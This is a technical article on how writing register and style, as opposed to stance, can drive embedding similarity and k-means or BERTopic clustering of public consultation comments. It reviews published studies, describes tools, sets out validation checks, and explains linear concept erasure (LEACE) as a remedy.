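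Fan and colleagues' court summaries show how much the unwanted terms can matter. The researchers collected summaries of the same US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the court archive Oyez, then searched for each summary's counterpart from another source. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the counterpart came first in 72% of searches between LexisNexis and Oyez, but in only 26% between LexisNexis and Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues suggest that LexisNexis and Oyez match better because both write technical summaries in a similar style. The sources may also select different facts, so style probably accounts for only part of the gap.

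### Splitting four comments into two groups

The example with three invented numbers per comment illustrates the formula, this time with strengths of 1 for the shared topic, 0.3 for stance and 0.4 for register.

| Comment | Topic | Stance | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, for | 1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Informal, for | 1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Formal, against | 1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Informal, against | 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

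Each vector has a squared length of 1 + 0.09 + 0.16, or 1.25. Dividing the dot products by 1.25 gives the cosine similarities.

| Pair of comments | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same stance, different registers | 1 + 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.93 | 0.744 |
| Opposite stances, same register | 1 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 1.07 | 0.856 |
| Opposite stances, different registers | 1 − 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.75 | 0.600 |
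| Unrelated topics, same stance and register | 0 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.200 |

In the last row, the second comment is about a different topic, such as library opening hours, with its own direction. The calculation also assumes that approval has the same direction for every proposal. Without that assumption, the similarity would be even lower, at 0.128.

This invented model places the formal supporter's comment closer to the formal opponent's than to the informal supporter's. A developer who tested the model on a mixture of topics would miss this problem, because the model separates topics very well. Even the least similar pair of comments on the street closure scores three times as high as the pair on unrelated topics.

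K-means also groups the officer's four comments by register, putting a supporter and an opponent in each group. It looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between the comments and their group's centre. If the groups follow register, each comment differs from its centre only in stance, by 0.3, so the total is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. If they follow stance, each comment differs from its centre only in register, by 0.4, so the total is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. The other possible splits have higher totals, at 0.67 for one comment against three and 1.00 for pairs that share neither stance nor register.

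### When register outweighs stance

The same calculation works for any strengths. With a topic of strength *t*, a stance of ±*a* and a register of ±*b*, the similarity of two comments that share only their stance, minus that of two comments that share only their register, is

$$\frac{2(a^2-b^2)}{t^2+a^2+b^2}$$

This difference is negative whenever *b* is larger than *a*, which means register has more influence than stance. The strength of the topic appears only in the denominator, so it can shrink the difference but can't reverse it. If the topic had a strength of 3 instead of 1, the two similarities would be 0.965 and 0.981. Both are close to 1, but the groups would still follow register. A high average similarity, like the 0.98 for rule-based dialect rewrites, is therefore weak evidence that groups follow stance.

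So far, half the comments have been formal and half in favour, but real consultations are rarely so even. Suppose a share *p* of the comments is formal and a share *q* is in favour, with no link between the two. The variance due to register is 4*b*²*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance due to stance is 4*a*²*q*(1 − *q*). Splitting the comments along either property removes its variance from the distances to the centres, so the clustering groups comments by register when register has the larger variance.

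Because of this, a rare style has less influence than a common one. If only 10% of the comments are informal and opinion is evenly divided, the strengths in the example give a variance of 0.058 for register and 0.090 for stance. The groups now follow stance, even though the gap between formal and informal comments is as wide as before. To predict the groups, the officer needs to know how many residents write in each style as well as how similar the matched comments are.

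A similar rule holds for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions instead of three. Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Ding and He proved in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* that principal components solve a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which a text can belong to a group by degrees. A k-means split into two groups therefore tends to follow the direction with the most variance.

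That direction may represent neither stance nor register. In Liu and Shu's Reddit comments, the strongest direction accounted for only 3–4% of the variance in embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2 and BGE-base, and the ten strongest together accounted for 21–23%. Those comments covered many subjects, but comments on one proposal also differ in their arguments. Some residents write about lost trade, and others about safety or buses. If these arguments vary more than stance and register do, the groups will reflect the arguments.

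### Crossing topic with style

Icard and colleagues designed their main experiment to compare the effects of topic and style. They used Queneau's versions of one story about a bus journey, told in different styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes*, a French book that reports many events in one ironic style. They then had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's versions in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's styles, to get every combination of topic and style.

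| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | The bus story, rewritten in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's items, rewritten in Queneau's styles |

Each class has 73 texts in French and 73 in English. Icard and colleagues embedded them with 12 models and measured the average distance of the texts in each class from its centre. If variety in style moves embeddings apart, the classes on the right should be more spread out than those on the left. If variety in topic does, the classes in the bottom row should be more spread out than those in the top row.

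Classes with many topics were more spread out in 46 of 48 comparisons. Variety in style also increased the spread in all 24 comparisons between classes with many topics. But among the versions of the bus story, it did so for only eight models in French and five in English. For six of the other seven models in English, variety in style reduced the spread by a statistically significant amount. The officer's comments also share a topic, so the effect of style on their spread may be hard to predict.

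The prompts may explain part of the English result. The prompt for the English rewrites of the bus story had a limit of fewer than 30 words, while the French prompt had none. Very short versions may keep different details of the story, which would move them apart even though they share a style. If so, the comparison understates the effect of style in English.

Icard and colleagues also compared Fénéon's originals directly with Queneau's. Fénéon's, which cover many topics, were more spread out than Queneau's, which cover many styles, for nine models in French and eleven in English. Three of the four exceptions came from XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBERT, language models without embedding training, which matches the greater sensitivity to style that such models showed on other tests. How far topic outweighs style must also depend on the texts, though, and Fénéon's vary widely in topic, from politics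 to crime.

Like the readability results, all these distances come from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort them. Icard and colleagues averaged 30 runs of the projection with different random starting points, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not distortions common to all of them. They reported the two-dimensional results because those fitted their predictions best. Projections to five and ten dimensions gave weaker results in the same direction.

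The effect of topic appeared so regularly that it is unlikely to be an artefact of the projection. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, and the officer can't use them to work out how far a change of register would move a comment in the full embedding.

### Ten versions of the same answer

Search engines rank texts by their similarity to a query, so search is another way to test the influence of style. *Writing Style Matters* (2025) pairs questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages that answer them. GPT-4o rewrote every passage nine times, once with no style instructions and eight times in different styles, including concise and formal, clear and simple, slangy with emojis, friendly with personal anecdotes, and emotive with metaphors.

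Nine embedding models and BM25, a keyword-search method, then ranked the ten versions of each passage by their similarity to the question. If style made no difference, every version would have an average rank of about 5.5. The study's unfairness score multiplies the gap between the best and worst average ranks by the standard deviation of all ten averages. It is 0 if the averages are identical and about 26 if the versions come in the same order for every question.

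| Model | Unfairness score |
|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 1.10 |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b | 1.35 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 3.30 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 5.75 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 11.29 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 16.14 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.29 |

The last three are among the best models on standard benchmarks, so a model can do well on benchmarks and still treat styles unequally. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct ranked the original Wikipedia passage first for almost every question. A version of LLM2Vec scored far lower than SFR-Embedding-2_R even though both were built from Mistral-7B, so how a model is trained seems to matter more than which language model it starts from.

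Most of the models ranked informal and emotive versions lower. The slangy version usually ranked lowest among those about as long as the original, while the friendly and emotive versions ranked lowest among the four longer ones. GPT-4o may have dropped or blurred some facts when it added emojis or metaphors, which would partly justify the lower ranks. But the informal versions can't have lost many of the words in the questions, since BM25 ranked all the versions about equally.

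The study then restyled the questions as well. Most models favored the passage written in the same style as the question, whether slangy, technical or friendly. Missing facts can't explain this, because the same passage ranked higher or lower depending on the question's style. Of the three exceptions, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct still favored the original, while SFR-Embedding-2_R and multilingual-e5-large-instruct still favored the clear and simple version. The latter two were also the only models whose training data included texts written by language models, which may explain this.

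A model that favors matching styles is a more serious problem for the officer than one that gives every informal comment a slightly lower score. The second model treats residents unequally, but the first pulls informal comments together and away from formal ones.

Ranks don't show how large these effects are. All ten versions say roughly the same thing, so a tiny difference in similarity can determine their order. Testing whether style can outweigh meaning requires texts that differ in both.

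### One false fact against a faithful rewrite

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compares the effects of style and factual content in a benchmark called FOF-Bench. Each item has an anchor passage, from a source such as Wikipedia, a scientific abstract or a short story, and two texts to compare with it. One is a faithful rewrite in a different style, usually much wordier, and the other is a near-copy with one false fact. In one item, the anchor describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium". A language model wrote both versions, with instructions to preserve every fact in the rewrite.

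Adeola used the benchmark to train a model that is less sensitive to style, but the results for the base model before this training are more useful here. The base model, F2LLM-v2-80M, is a small embedding model with 80 million parameters. It gave the near-copy a higher similarity to the anchor than the faithful rewrite on 99.58% of the 8,327 test items, or all but about 35. The average similarity to the anchor was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

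Adeola tested the same model on DiSC, a collection in which each source text has several versions in different styles. Of the texts closest to a given version, 98.8% came from the same source. When the model had to choose between a restyled version of the same text and one of another text, it was right 99.9% of the time. Style therefore hardly interferes with finding the right source, but a change of style and length changes the distance between texts far more than one false fact does.

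A near-copy is false in one detail but agrees with the anchor in all the others, so its meaning is still very close, and a score of 0.99 might be reasonable for a search engine. The preference for near-copies is a problem only when the changed detail is the one that matters, as when a comment changes "support" to "oppose".

A reversal of meaning can have even less effect than that. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96 with SONAR, a sentence encoder, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is only one pair, but it shows that negating a sentence can move the score in the wrong direction.

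### How much of the effect is length

Length is a large confounder in FOF-Bench. The anchors and near-copies both average 116 words, while the rewrites average 574. The base model may have scored the rewrites lower because of their length as well as their style.

The results suggest that added length lowered the rewrites' scores. Adeola divided the items into four equal groups by how much longer the rewrite was than the anchor. In the group with the smallest increases, the rewrite scored an average of 0.12 below the near-copy. In the group with the largest increases, where rewrites were at least 6.7 times as long as the anchor, the average gap was 0.22. About 17% of the rewrites exceeded the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, so the program cut off their endings, along with any facts they contained.

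Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the near-copies still had a clear lead in the group with the smallest increases in length. But that group includes rewrites up to 3.6 times as long as the anchor. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from style would require rewrites of equal length. Adeola also didn't have people check whether the rewrites kept every fact.

Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments, each at least 150 words long, to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then measured the average similarity between comments at each length. With BGE-base, the average rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Both are semantic embedding models, so training for meaning does not by itself prevent length from affecting similarity.

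With a model like BGE-base, long letters will tend to have similar embeddings partly because they are long. Matching comments by length, as for a formality probe, helps avoid mistaking this length effect for an effect of register.

### Opposite opinions in nearly the same words

False facts in scientific abstracts are quite different from public opinions. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, ran a similar test on opinions that people wrote for surveys and online discussions about topics including abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage in Seattle.

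They first used the opinions as people had written them. For each participant, they took one statement the participant had rated higher and one the participant had rated lower, and checked which had the higher cosine similarity to the participant's own text. Across 11 datasets, the higher-rated statement was closer 58–65% of the time with the four models in the table, compared with 50% for guessing, so cosine similarity contains only a little information about agreement.

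The harder test resembles FOF-Bench. GPT-4o rewrote real participants' opinions twice, once with the same stance in different words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. An embedding model is right if it places the same-stance version closer to the original.

| Model | Natural opinions (% correct) | Rewritten opinions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
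| E5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

On 875 of these items, all-mpnet-base-v2 placed the opposite opinion closer 92% of the time. Only Sentence-T5-XL came close to the accuracy of random guessing. Grouping comments by these similarities would often put a resident with an opponent who happened to use the same words.

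Blair and colleagues explain the results with a version of Fan and colleagues' sum. They divide the difference between two similarities into a part due to preference, which covers stance and values, and a "nuisance" part due to style and wording. Cosine similarity adds the two parts and gives neither more weight. When people who agree also use similar words, both parts have the same sign and the score looks reliable. With the rewritten opinions, the two parts have opposite signs.

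The drop in accuracy doesn't establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the success on natural opinions comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The rewrites make the difference in wording as large as possible, so a model with a moderate sensitivity to stance would fail them too, even if that sensitivity helped it with natural opinions. The vectors do contain information about stance. When Blair and colleagues fitted a linear map to participants' votes, the same Sentence-T5-XL vectors ordered 81% of the rewritten opinions correctly. But as with style, stance can be detectable in an embedding without having much effect on the distances.

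The test also measures more than style. GPT-4o was told to change the vocabulary, framing and sentence structure of the version with the same stance, and a new framing can bring in a new argument. In Blair and colleagues' example, the original says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The rewrite keeps the point about religion but never says that the thing should be legal, so a human reader might also be unsure which version is closer to the original.

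People, too, judge similarity partly by how a text is written. Qiu and colleagues asked people to compare chatbot answers for meaning, form and overall similarity. Overall similarity correlated with meaning at 0.71 after controlling for form, and with form at 0.33 after controlling for meaning. The scores of a model that perfectly reproduced human ratings of overall similarity would therefore still depend partly on how a text is written. To group opinions, the officer needs a narrower kind of similarity than most people have in mind.

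### Why opposing views on one question are the hard case

With Adeola's base model, the same sensitivity to style can be harmless in one task and decisive in another. In DiSC, two versions of a text in different styles had an average similarity of 0.79, so a change of style lowered the score by about 0.21. This almost never led to the wrong source, because texts from other sources were even less similar. In FOF-Bench, one false fact lowered the score by only 0.008, so a change of style with an effect many times smaller than in DiSC would outweigh it.

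Style presumably matters most where differences in meaning are small, as they likely are between opposing views on a single question. Sorting letters by subject is much like the search through DiSC, while separating supporters of the street closure from opponents is closer to FOF-Bench.

This remains an inference because none of these experiments varied register and stance separately on the same question. FOF-Bench changes facts instead of opinions, and Blair and colleagues' rewrites change vocabulary and framing along with style. Real opponents and supporters also tend to make different arguments. Opponents might bring up lost trade where supporters bring up safety, and those differences can move their comments apart even when the word "oppose" itself barely changes the embedding. The danger is greatest for short comments that state a position and give few reasons, because they contain little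 else to separate the two sides.

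## Checking whether a grouping of opinions follows meaning or style

Writing style can directly distort a consultation only if the software compares what people wrote. Some tools compare votes instead, and others use language models to process each comment. The council officer should find out what a tool bases its groups on before checking whether those groups follow style.

### Tools that group votes and tools that group text

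Polis, an online platform for large public discussions, groups people by their votes. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes how these groups help identify statements that divide people and statements that all the groups support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that the software uses k-means to group participants with similar votes. Two participants who vote the same way are therefore grouped the same way, however they write. Style could still affect the votes, because a rude or confusing statement may lose "agree" votes from people who share its view.

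Communalytic, a research tool for analysing social media, groups posts by reducing their embeddings to a few dimensions and then clustering them with k-means, HDBSCAN or a third method (Social Media Lab, *Introducing the New Topic Analyzer in Communalytic*, 2024). BERTopic also uses HDBSCAN by default to find dense groups. Libraries such as *EVōC*, which specialises in clustering embeddings, make it easy for any analyst to group text this way.

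Talk to the City, which turns interviews and survey answers into reports, seems to have changed its method. A page of personal notes titled *Talk to the City* describes a tool that clusters texts with BERTopic, but the AI Objectives Institute's current code page for the tool describes one that uses language models and organises similar claims into a tree of topics and subtopics. An officer who reads about a tool should check that the description matches the version in use.

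The UK government's Consult relies on prompts to a language model. According to *Consult*, a record the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, the model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists topics from batches of responses with the same label, merges similar topics, rewords them neutrally and matches every response to them. The team has released these steps as an open-source package, ThemeFinder.

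The team had also tried BERTopic. Users often found its topics hard to understand and couldn't easily replace them with their own list. It was difficult to assign several topics to one response or to tell the software what the consultation had asked. None of these complaints was about style. DSIT reports, without giving figures, that Consult's themes are robust to spelling and grammar errors.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares another tool built on language models with designs that included clustering. In one of these designs, a language model broke each response into points, k-means grouped the points' embeddings, and the language model named each group after reading its most central points. This version found 81% of the themes that human analysts found. The final tool found about 75% in its main blind test, although the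 two tests may have used different data. The department preferred the final tool because it was more consistent and flexible, so the comparison isn't evidence that embeddings failed.

These scores measure whether the right themes appear on the list, but a list can be complete even if style affects who is placed under each theme. The same limitation applies to *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (2025), which reports coherent topics from citizens' proposals on Brazil's national participation platform.

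### Opposite opinions in the same group

Blair and colleagues found that stance has only a weak effect on many embeddings, so a model might group supporters with opponents even if every resident wrote in the same register. Social Media Lab illustrates this with the posts "I like apples", "I hate oranges" and "I need a car". Its Topic Analyzer would group the first two because both express preferences about fruit. That grouping is sensible for a tool that finds topics, but it would mislead an officer who read the groups as opinions.

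Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, measured the problem with arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users add supporting and opposing arguments beneath a claim. They calculated the cosine similarities of agreeing pairs and opposing pairs, then compared the two distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

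Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of each kind of pair whose similarity falls in interval *i*. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. For all-mpnet-base-v2 it was 0.004, so the similarity score was almost useless for telling whether two arguments agreed. NV-Embed-v1, a far larger model that led the main embedding benchmark at the time, also failed to separate the two kinds of pair.

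Ghafouri and colleagues then trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to recognise stance. Half of the training used triplets of a claim, an argument for it and an argument against it, with the same form of loss as StyleDistance. The other half used pairs. For a pair at distance *d*, the loss is

$$L=y\,d+(1-y)\max(m-d,\,0)$$

where *y* is 1 if the arguments agree and 0 if they don't. Training pulls agreeing arguments together and pushes opposing ones apart until they are at least *m* away from each other. The researchers tested the model on debates it had not seen, and used a standard set of human similarity ratings to check whether it could still recognise similar meanings.

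| Version of all-mpnet-base-v2 | Separation of agreeing and opposing pairs | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Small set of added weights trained | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| All weights retrained | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Both trained versions in the table use an *m* of 0.4. Retraining all the weights separated the stances best but damaged the model's ability to measure similarity in general, so the researchers chose the version with added weights. A separation of 0.44 still leaves a large overlap between the scores of agreeing and opposing pairs. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, an agreeing pair would score higher than an opposing pair about 75% of the time, compared with 53% for the original model.

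The researchers also searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for tweets similar to "Abortion is healthcare" and "Abortion is murder". With the original model, four of the five closest matches to the first query were tweets by Republicans who rejected the claim, such as one saying that abortion is "NOT healthcare". With the modified model, the share of matches from the expected party rose from 76% to 91% for the first query and from 67% to 80% for the second.

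The improvement is probably real, but the figures are rough. The researchers used the same similarity threshold for both models, and the trained model returned only 15 tweets. Its 80% is 12 of those 15, while the original model's 67% is 95 of 141. They also judged stance by party instead of reading each tweet. A version trained only on pairs scored 64% on the second query, slightly below the original.

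The training labels can also be wrong for opinion grouping. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two arguments against the same claim as agreeing with each other. One resident might oppose a Saturday closure because it would hurt the shops, and another because the street should be closed all week. Both oppose the proposal, but a council probably wouldn't want to report them as one view. None of the tests varied register, so they don't show whether the trained model would group formal and informal supporters together.

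Ghafouri and colleagues prefer embeddings to a classifier that processes two texts at once because embeddings are faster. They estimate that comparing every pair among 1,000 sentences would take about 4.5 hours with such a classifier and 4.5 minutes with embeddings. Embeddings save much less time when there is only one proposal, because the classifier needs only 1,000 comparisons to check 1,000 comments against it. Consult's first step works this way. In DSIT's test, its labels for agreement matched those of a senior policy adviser about 85% of the time, comparable to the human labellers.

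### What a grouping by register does to residents

Suppose that 100 residents comment on the street closure, and that supporters tend to write more formally than opponents.

| | Formal | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Against | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The software produces two clusters, one with all the formal comments and one with all the informal ones. The officer reads a few comments from each, finds mostly supporters in the formal cluster and mostly opponents in the informal one, and reports 55 residents for and 45 against, when the true figures are 60 and 40.

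The total is only five off, but 25 comments are in the wrong group. Fifteen supporters are counted as opponents and ten opponents as supporters, so most of the errors cancel out. The officer has misreported only the people who write differently from most of their own side, namely every informal supporter and every formal opponent.

Grouping opinions by style can split a single view in two, making it look less common than it is or making it disappear. Department for Transport analysts mention a suggestion by the research company Savanta that a main theme should appear in at least 5% of responses. If eight of the 100 residents ask for an exemption for disabled drivers, their view passes that threshold. But if four of them write formally and four informally, and the software puts them in separate groups, each group has only 4% of responses and falls below it.

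The other harm is that two views merge, because the ten formal opponents end up in a cluster labelled as support. A summary based on the most typical comments in that cluster may never mention their objection, in which case the council won't know to answer it. The department advises its analysts to write phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages, partly because the people who respond to a consultation aren't a representative sample. Following that advice makes the error in the total less important, but the summary may still leave out the objection.

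None of the experiments or tool evaluations described so far measures how style or dialect affects clusters of real participants' opinions. These harms are inferred from other kinds of text, such as encyclopedia passages, stories, tweets and opinions rewritten by a language model.

The closest measured evidence comes from the Department for Transport, which used 1,204 respondents' answers to three questions to check whether its tool matched responses to themes less accurately for some groups of people. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, with a standard error of 0.02. This is compatible with no difference or with a drop of up to about 0.05.

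This is reassuring about that tool, but it is weak evidence about embedding clusters because language models did the matching. The department also notes that recruiting respondents through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies, suggests they had a minimum level of English. A person's main language is also only a rough guide to how they write.

### Labelling a sample

Published studies can't establish whether a particular grouping is sound, so the officer has to check it. The quality scores that clustering software reports can't replace this check. One common score, the silhouette coefficient, compares each text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. In the earlier four-comment example, where register had a strength of 0.4 and stance 0.3, the average silhouette is 0.33 for the grouping by register and zero for the grouping by stance, so the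 wrong grouping scores higher.

The check begins with people who haven't seen the clusters labelling a random sample of perhaps 200 comments. They label each comment as for, against or unclear, and as formal or informal. Ideally, different people assign the two kinds of label, so that the writing style doesn't influence the judgement of the opinion. The officer should also decide in advance how to treat comments in which style and meaning overlap, such as "perhaps it might help a little".

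Two people should label some of the same comments independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label nearly everything "for" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both people label 60% of the comments "for" and 40% "against", they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.38/0.48, or 0.79. The Department for Transport recommends reporting both observed agreement and kappa, since kappa can be low when one label is much more common than the other.

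Disagreement between labellers also limits how well any clusters can match the labels. On the ten questions where the department compared human analysts with each other, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.77. Those analysts were assigning themes, which is harder than judging whether someone supports a proposal. But if people can't agree on a comment's stance, the officer shouldn't count its placement in a cluster as an error.

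### Comparing the clusters with both sets of labels

The officer next counts how many comments with each label fall in each cluster. For two labels and two clusters, the phi coefficient measures how strongly they are associated. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 or −1 if they match perfectly. In the example of 100 comments, the formal cluster has 45 supporters and 10 opponents, and the informal cluster has 15 supporters and 30 opponents, so

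$$\phi=\frac{45\times30-15\times10}{\sqrt{60\times40\times55\times45}}=0.49$$

The clusters match stance moderately well only because supporters in this consultation tend to write formally, not because the clustering uses stance. Chance would produce an association this strong in fewer than one in 100,000 samples of this size, so an officer who checked only stance might accept the grouping as moderately good.

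In this example, the clusters have a phi of 1 with register, which shows that they divide the opinions exactly by style. But a high phi with register doesn't by itself prove there is a problem. Clusters that matched stance perfectly would still have a phi of 0.49 with register, because stance and register are correlated in this data.

The officer can separate the effects of stance and register by holding one label constant and varying the other. Among the 60 supporters, all 45 formal comments are in one cluster and all 15 informal comments are in the other, so register affects the grouping of comments that share a stance. The 55 formal comments are all in the same cluster, whether they come from supporters or opponents, so stance makes no difference among them. Real clusters will be less clear-cut, but the officer can compare the sizes of the two effects in the same way.

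Software such as BERTopic may produce twenty clusters instead of two, and most of them may follow the arguments people make. The officer then needs to give each comment a third label for its main argument. If two clusters share a stance and an argument but differ in register, that is a sign that the software has split one view. Cramér's V extends phi to more than two clusters and runs from 0 to 1.

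### Rewriting comments in another register

These comparisons can't show that register caused the grouping. Informal supporters might write more about safety and formal ones more about trade, and the software might be grouping them by topic. To find out, the officer changes the register of some comments and keeps everything else the same.

A person or a language model rewrites perhaps 40 of the sampled comments, making formal ones informal and informal ones formal. Each rewrite should keep the stance, the reasons, any hedging and roughly the same length, and someone else checks that it does before the officer embeds it. With k-means, the officer keeps the original cluster centres and assigns each rewritten comment to the nearest one, because clustering again from scratch could move comments for reasons unrelated to the rewriting.

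As in the test for dialect, the officer needs controls. One rewords each comment in its original register, because some comments lie so close to a boundary between groups that any change of wording would move them across it. The other reverses each comment's stance but keeps its register. The results might look like this.

| Version of the 40 comments | Comments that change cluster (invented) |
|---|---|
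| Reworded in the same register | 4 |
| Rewritten in the other register | 16 |
| Stance reversed, same register | 10 |

Changing the register moves 12 more comments to a different cluster than simple rewording does, and changing the stance moves six more. Register therefore has about twice as much influence as stance in this case, and the officer shouldn't present the clusters as groups of people who agree. If the clusters followed register exactly, as in the example of 100 comments, every change of register would move a comment and no change of stance would.

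Forty comments give only a rough estimate. If 16 move, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 55%. The reversed versions may also understate the effect of stance if they change only "support" to "oppose", because real opponents usually give different reasons too.

HDBSCAN can leave a comment without a cluster, so the check needs to count rewrites that become unassigned as well as those that move between clusters. If informal rewrites often end up unassigned, some residents may drop out of the report entirely.

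### Repeating the analysis with other models and seeds

K-means starts from random centres, and BERTopic's default method for reducing dimensions is also partly random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so running the same analysis with ten different seeds shows how much the grouping depends on those choices. If 8% of comments change cluster between seeds, small differences between groups aren't very reliable.

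The adjusted Rand index is a convenient way to compare two groupings, even when they have different numbers of clusters. It measures how often the groupings agree, across all pairs of comments, on whether the two comments belong together, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example of 100 comments, the index is 1 between the clusters and register but only 0.24 between the clusters and stance.

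Stable clusters aren't necessarily right, since a strong effect of register will appear with every seed. A better test is to repeat the clustering with other embedding models, especially ones trained on different data. If the grouping changes a great deal from one model to another, it reflects the choice of model as well as the residents' opinions. If the models agree, the reason could still be that they share a sensitivity to style. The officer can check for this by clustering the comments with a style embedding model such as StyleDistance. If the semantic model's clusters match the style model's clusters more closely than they match the stance labels, register or some other aspect of style is a likely cause of the grouping.

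The Department for Transport advises testing a single change, such as a new model, over several runs with the random seeds and settings kept fixed. Otherwise, random variation can look like an improvement. An officer who tries six models and keeps the one that best matches the stance labels also risks choosing one that matched well by chance. The officer can avoid this by using half of the labelled sample to choose the model and the other half to test it.

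### Asking people to judge pairs

The last check doesn't depend on the register labels. The officer draws random pairs of comments, half from the same cluster and half from different clusters, and asks people who can't see the clusters whether the two residents in each pair take the same position on the proposal. *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection* (Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens, 2024) describes a similar task for news recommendation, where a system that offers diverse viewpoints has to detect whether two articles express the same one.

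If the judges are asked to rate how similar two comments are overall, their answers will partly reflect style, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' study. The judges also need to see the council's question, because a comment that says only "I disagree" has no clear stance without it. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out training examples of this kind because an embedding model processes each text in isolation.

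In the example of 100 comments, accurate judges would find that 64% of pairs from the same cluster agree, compared with 39% of pairs from different clusters. If the clusters separated comments for and against perfectly, the figures would be 100% and 0%. The software has therefore caused both harms, putting people with opposite views together in 36% of same-cluster pairs and separating people with the same view in 39% of different-cluster pairs. Estimates from 100 pairs of each kind would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

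Hiding the clusters is important because people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. Department for Transport researchers measured an F1 score of 0.75 when they compared their tool's theme assignments with labels that people had produced independently, and 0.93 when researchers instead reviewed the assignments and corrected those they disagreed with. The two tests used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to this tendency. But an officer who reads a finished cluster and asks whether its comments belong together will probably decide that they do.

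## Reducing the influence of style, and what each method costs

If the checks show that register moves comments between clusters, the officer can remove register from the embeddings, rewrite the comments before embedding them, or group residents by something other than text similarity. Any of these can lose part of what residents said, especially when people on opposite sides of the question tend to write differently.

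### Removing register with linear erasure

The easiest method, linear erasure, keeps the embedding model and changes only the vectors. It applies one fixed transformation to every embedding, after which a linear classifier trained to predict a chosen property can do no better than give every text the same probability. The usual choice is least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived and tested in *LEACE*. *MUtE* (2026), a paper on erasure, still calls it the state of the art for linear methods.

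LEACE starts from labels. The officer marks each comment as formal or informal, which gives a variable *Z*ⱼ for each category *j* that is 1 for comments in the category and 0 for the rest. If *p*ⱼ is the share of comments in the category, the covariance between *Z*ⱼ and the *i*th number in the embedding is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=p_j\left(\mathrm E[X_i\mid Z_j=1]-\mathrm E[X_i]\right)$$

This is zero when the category has the same average as the whole collection. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers become useless exactly when this holds for every category and dimension. A linear classifier's average score for the formal comments equals its score for the average formal vector, so if the formal and informal averages are the same, both groups get the same average score.

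Many transformations meet this condition, including one that replaces every embedding with the same vector. LEACE therefore looks for the matrix *P* and constant **b** that change the embeddings least:

$$\min_{P,\mathbf b}\ \mathrm E\lVert P\mathbf X+\mathbf b-\mathbf X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(P\mathbf X+\mathbf b,\mathbf Z)=0$$

The solution is a formula, so the program doesn't need to search for it:

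$$r(\mathbf x)=\mathbf x-W^{+}QW(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

The program subtracts the average embedding **μ** and multiplies by *W*, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. The matrix *Q* then keeps only the part along directions related to the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of the embedding that the labels can account for, and the program subtracts it from the original embedding.

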